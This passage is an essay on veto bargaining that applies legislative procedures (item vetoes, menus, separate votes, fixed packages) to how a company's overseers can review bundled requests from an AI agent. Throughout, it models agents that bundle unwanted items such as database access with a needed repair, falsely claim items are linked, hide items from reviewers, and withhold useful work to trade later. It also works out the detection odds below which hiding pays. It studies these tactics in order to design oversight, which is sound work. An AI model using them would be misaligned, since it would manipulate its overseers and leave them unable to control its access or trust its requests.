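A proposer can also offer several options and let the vetoer choose one or refuse them all. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) examines when a proposer would want to do this. Its examples include search committees, which often put forward several candidates, and bills that authorize spending up to some limit, which let the executive choose any amount within it.

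In one model, the options lie on a line between the status quo and the proposer's ideal, and the proposer does not know the vetoer's ideal. Adding a moderate option makes a veto less likely, but a vetoer who would have accepted the proposer's favourite may now choose the moderate option instead.

Suppose the agent wants ten hours of database access and currently has none, and the overseer's ideal is somewhere between the two. The overseer accepts ten hours if its ideal is at least five. In the next table, the agent cares only about the average number of hours it gets, and the probability of each possible overseer ideal rises or falls linearly from zero to ten hours.

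| What the agent believes about the overseer's ideal | Offer of ten hours only | Best single offer | Any number up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low figures are likelier | 2.5 | 3.0 (by offering 6.7) | 3.3 |
| All figures are equally likely | 5 | 5 (by offering 10) | 5 |
| High figures are likelier | 7.5 | 7.5 (by offering 10) | 6.7 |

When low figures are more likely, the agent does best by letting the overseer choose freely, so the overseer gets exactly what it wants. Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the chances fall steadily between the status quo and the proposer's ideal, or if the proposer is risk-averse enough. When high figures are more likely and the proposer cares only about the average, it should offer only its own ideal. In intermediate cases, the best menu often sets a minimum, for example by allowing any number of hours from four to ten.

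The vetoer therefore gets less choice when the proposer thinks they probably agree. Studies of delegation usually find the reverse, that a boss gives more freedom to a subordinate who shares the boss's aims. The findings differ because the boss wants to use what the subordinate knows, while the proposer offers choice only to avoid a veto. By inference, an agent might offer fewer options to an overseer who had approved nearly everything before.

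Knowing more about the vetoer's preferences has a similar effect. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, the proposer thinks the vetoer's ideal is around 0.45 on a scale where the proposer's own is 1. As the proposer becomes more certain of this, the smallest option on the menu rises towards 0.9, which the vetoer likes no more than the status quo. In the access example, an overseer who wanted four and a half hours would have to choose between about nine hours and none. An agent trained on thousands of approvals could learn a company's preferences well enough to have little reason to offer a real choice.

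An overseer could instead require every request for the repair to include the repair alone as one option, so that the overseer could always get 6. The agent would then need a second option worth at least 6 to the overseer. The best one for the agent is the repair, the rewrite and the tests together, which gives each side 9. The result is the same as when the overseer could get the repair immediately from someone else. This rule depends on the agent honestly offering a repair that works alone.

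### Demanding separate votes

In the US House of Representatives, any member may break up a bundle by demanding separate votes if the question contains at least two distinct proposals, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice*. The demand needs no vote and no one else's consent. To decide whether a question can be divided, the presiding officer considers only whether a substantive proposal remains when another is taken away, not whether the proposals are good.

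*A Brief History on the Division of the Question* (2010) traces the procedure, which splits a proposal into parts for separate votes, to the Continental Congress in 1776. In 1995 Republicans used it to hold nine separate votes on their own package of new House rules. In 2010 the House voted separately on each article of impeachment against Judge Thomas Porteous.

With this power, the overseer in the coding example would demand separate decisions, approve the repair and any tests, and refuse the rest. The agent would offer only the repair, as under an item veto, and each side would get 6. The main difference from an item veto is that a third party rules on whether the parts are separate. If the agent declared that the repair needed the database access, the overseer would not have to decide alone whether that was true.

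Thomas Jefferson doubted that anyone could judge well whether and how to divide a question. In a manual on parliamentary procedure reprinted by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, he asked who was to decide whether a question was "complicated or not" and how many parts it had. He thought members should propose amendments to separate the parts and let the whole House decide.

Under the House's test, the remaining words must also make sense as a proposal, which is easier to judge than whether the plan would still work. The U.S. Government Publishing Office gives the example of a resolution to adjourn that also authorizes the House to receive veto messages while it is away. The House can't divide it because the authorization would be nonsensical alone. But a request to move a company's data makes sense without the request to back it up first. A reviewer who applied the House's test would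 therefore allow separate votes on the two, and the data could be lost if only the move were approved.

The order of the votes can reduce this risk. When a member demands a separate vote on part of an amendment, the House usually votes on the rest first, so members know whether it passed before they decide on the disputed part. A reviewer who had just approved the data transfer would see why the backup mattered. If a system could cope with any two of three changes but not all three, reviewers voting on them one at a time could refuse the third after approving two.

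The rule has large gaps. Members can't divide a bill, so they can't use the procedure against an omnibus bill or a rider already in a bill. They also can't divide an amendment that replaces existing text, even if the new text covers several subjects, so a member can protect a bundle by writing it as a replacement. And the House can suspend the whole rule.

*Deconstructing Deem and Pass* (Krotoszynski, 2013) reports that since 1933 the US House of Representatives has been able to combine several independent bills and pass them with a single vote. A company that gave overseers a right to split an AI agent's bundled requests would also need to stop the agent from using a form of request that the right did not cover.

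### Packages that tie the overseer's hands

A body that could judge items separately sometimes chooses not to. Between 1988 and 2005, the United States closed military bases in five rounds. An independent commission drew up each list, and Congress could block the list only as a whole.

In an example with invented figures, seven members of a legislature each have a base in their district. Closing a base takes 5 points from its district and gives every district 1 point.

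| What closes | Districts that keep their base | Districts that lose it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | none | 0 |
| Three bases | +3 each | −2 each | 6 |
| All seven bases | none | +2 each | 14 |

Everyone gains if all seven bases close. But if members can strike single bases, any four members can form a majority, save their own bases and get 3 points each instead of 2. Nobody knows beforehand who will be in that majority, so all seven members have a reason to accept a rule against striking any base.

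Fast-track trade votes address a different problem. A foreign government has less reason to make a painful concession if Congress can later keep it and strike what the United States gave in return. Since the Trade Act of 1974, Congress has therefore agreed at various times to vote on trade agreements by a deadline and without amendments.

Miller shows the same problem with a single vetoer who can rewrite bills. Suppose current spending is 6 million, the legislature's ideal is 10 million and the executive's is 25 million. The executive would change the figure in any bill to 25 million. The legislature prefers 6 million to that, so it passes nothing. The executive would do better by credibly promising not to amend a bill for just under 14 million, because the legislature would then pass it and both prefer that figure to 6 million.

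An overseer with an item veto could similarly commit to leaving the rewrite alone whenever the agent included the tests, which would give each side 9 instead of 6. The executive in Indridason's model can't make such a commitment credible, but a company might, by setting its approval software so that this combination can only be approved or refused as a whole.

The protection depends on who chooses the package. A commission chose which bases to close, rather than the legislators whose districts would lose them. If the overseer specifies the repair, the rewrite and the tests, the agent cannot add anything. If the overseer instead promises to accept or reject as a whole whatever the agent sends, the overseer has only an ordinary package veto, and the agent will send the repair, the rewrite and the access.

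### How the procedures perform

The next table compares all these procedures in the coding example. The payoffs assume that the overseer notices every item and that the agent makes no false claims about which items belong together. The other columns are judgments based on the theory and cases so far, since nobody appears to have compared how these procedures work with AI agents.

| Procedure | Overseer, agent | Resists hostage-taking | Resists false links | Resists hidden items | Keeps useful exchanges | Reviewing effort |
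|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package veto | 0, 14 | no | no | no | sometimes | one decision, though a sound one means reading everything |
| Item veto | 6, 6 | yes | no | no | no | one decision per item |
| Alternating item veto | 9, 9 | yes | no | no | yes | each item, plus predicting the agent's replies |
| No partial enactment, one request | 6, 6 | yes | no | no | no | each item, plus predicting one reply |
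| No partial enactment, two requests | 9, 9 | yes | no | no | yes | the same, for both requests |
| Menu chosen by the agent | 0, 14 | no | no | no | sometimes | comparing the options |
| Menu that must include the repair alone | 9, 9 | yes | no | no | yes | comparing the options |
| Separate votes on demand | 6, 6 | yes | partly | no | no | each disputed item, plus a ruling |
| Package chosen by the overseer | 9, 9 | yes | partly | partly | yes | mostly before the request |

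The procedures do worst in the columns for false links and hidden items. Fox and Polborn acknowledge that enlarging an item defeats the alternating veto as well as the ordinary one. In the coding example, an overseer who believed a false link between the repair, the rewrite and the access would again get 0. Separate votes do better only if whoever rules on the link knows more about the software than the overseer does, or has time to test the claim.

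Every procedure that relies on the overseer's judgment of a list fails against hidden items. If the overseer would have struck the database access but overlooks it, the overseer loses 4 points whether or not the two sides take turns. A package that the overseer wrote in advance gives some protection, because a reviewer can check the finished work for anything outside the agreed list, although the reviewer still has to find it.

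The extra reviewing effort could also cancel out some or all of the alternating veto's 3-point gain over an ordinary item veto. When both sides think ahead, the alternating veto takes only a proposal and an acceptance. Otherwise, each round removes at least one item, so a list of 20 could take as many as 20 rounds.

Presidents who have both a total veto and an item veto seem to use them for different purposes. *Line-item vetoes as a coordination mechanism* (2024) found that total vetoes occurred when conflict with the legislature was stronger, and item vetoes when conflict was minimal and presidents had tight control over their coalitions. The paper interprets this use of item vetoes as a way of managing allies. Item vetoes could still constrain opponents, who may leave out whatever they expect the president to strike. The findings suggest that a company might want both powers, with an item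 veto for routine corrections and a total veto for an agent it no longer trusts.

### Whether to trade with an agent at all

The procedures that score 9 do so because they let the agent trade for something the overseer dislikes. This is an advantage only if an overseer should trade with an AI agent at all.

One answer is that it should, because the overseer gets 9 instead of 6. This reason holds even if no one cares about the agent's points. A company gains from the exchange if the tests are worth more to it than the trouble of re-checking a module.

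Trading may also make honesty more attractive to the agent. If the overseer refuses any request in which it notices a hidden item, and the agent's best honest request is worth 6 to it, the agent gains by hiding the rewrite and the access when the chance of detection is below 57%. If an open exchange is worth 9 to the agent, the threshold falls to 36%. An open offer also shows developers what the agent's objective rewards, which they might otherwise learn only from a bad outcome.

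Fox and Polborn note that the alternating veto treats the legislature and the executive as equals, neither with a better claim to represent the people. That conflicts with the usual reason for having a veto. The Roman Republic, for example, gave one to the tribune, whom the people elected, to balance an unelected Senate. A company and its AI agent are not equals either, and the company owes the agent no share of the gains.

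Trading could also teach the agent to hold work back. An agent that includes the tests with the repair unconditionally earns 4 points, while one that withholds them until the overseer allows the rewrite earns 9. If training rewards those points, the agent has a reason to withhold increasing amounts of useful work to trade later. An overseer who refuses every exchange removes that reason but goes without the tests.

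Finally, these procedures protect the overseer only to the extent that its scores are accurate. If the rewrite were unavailable, the alternating veto would let the agent exchange the tests for standing access to the customer database, because the overseer would get 7 instead of 6. But the score of −4 for that access may badly understate the harm of an irreversible leak. A similar trade would be much less worrying if it concerned only a module's style, which an engineer could restore in an afternoon.

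This suggests limiting exchanges to actions that the company can undo and whose downsides it can estimate. It could keep an item veto over access, permissions and anything else it would not trade away under any terms, and allow bargaining over the rest. In the coding example, the company could still accept the rewrite to get the tests. But if it could order the tests directly, it would have no reason to accept the rewrite in exchange for them.
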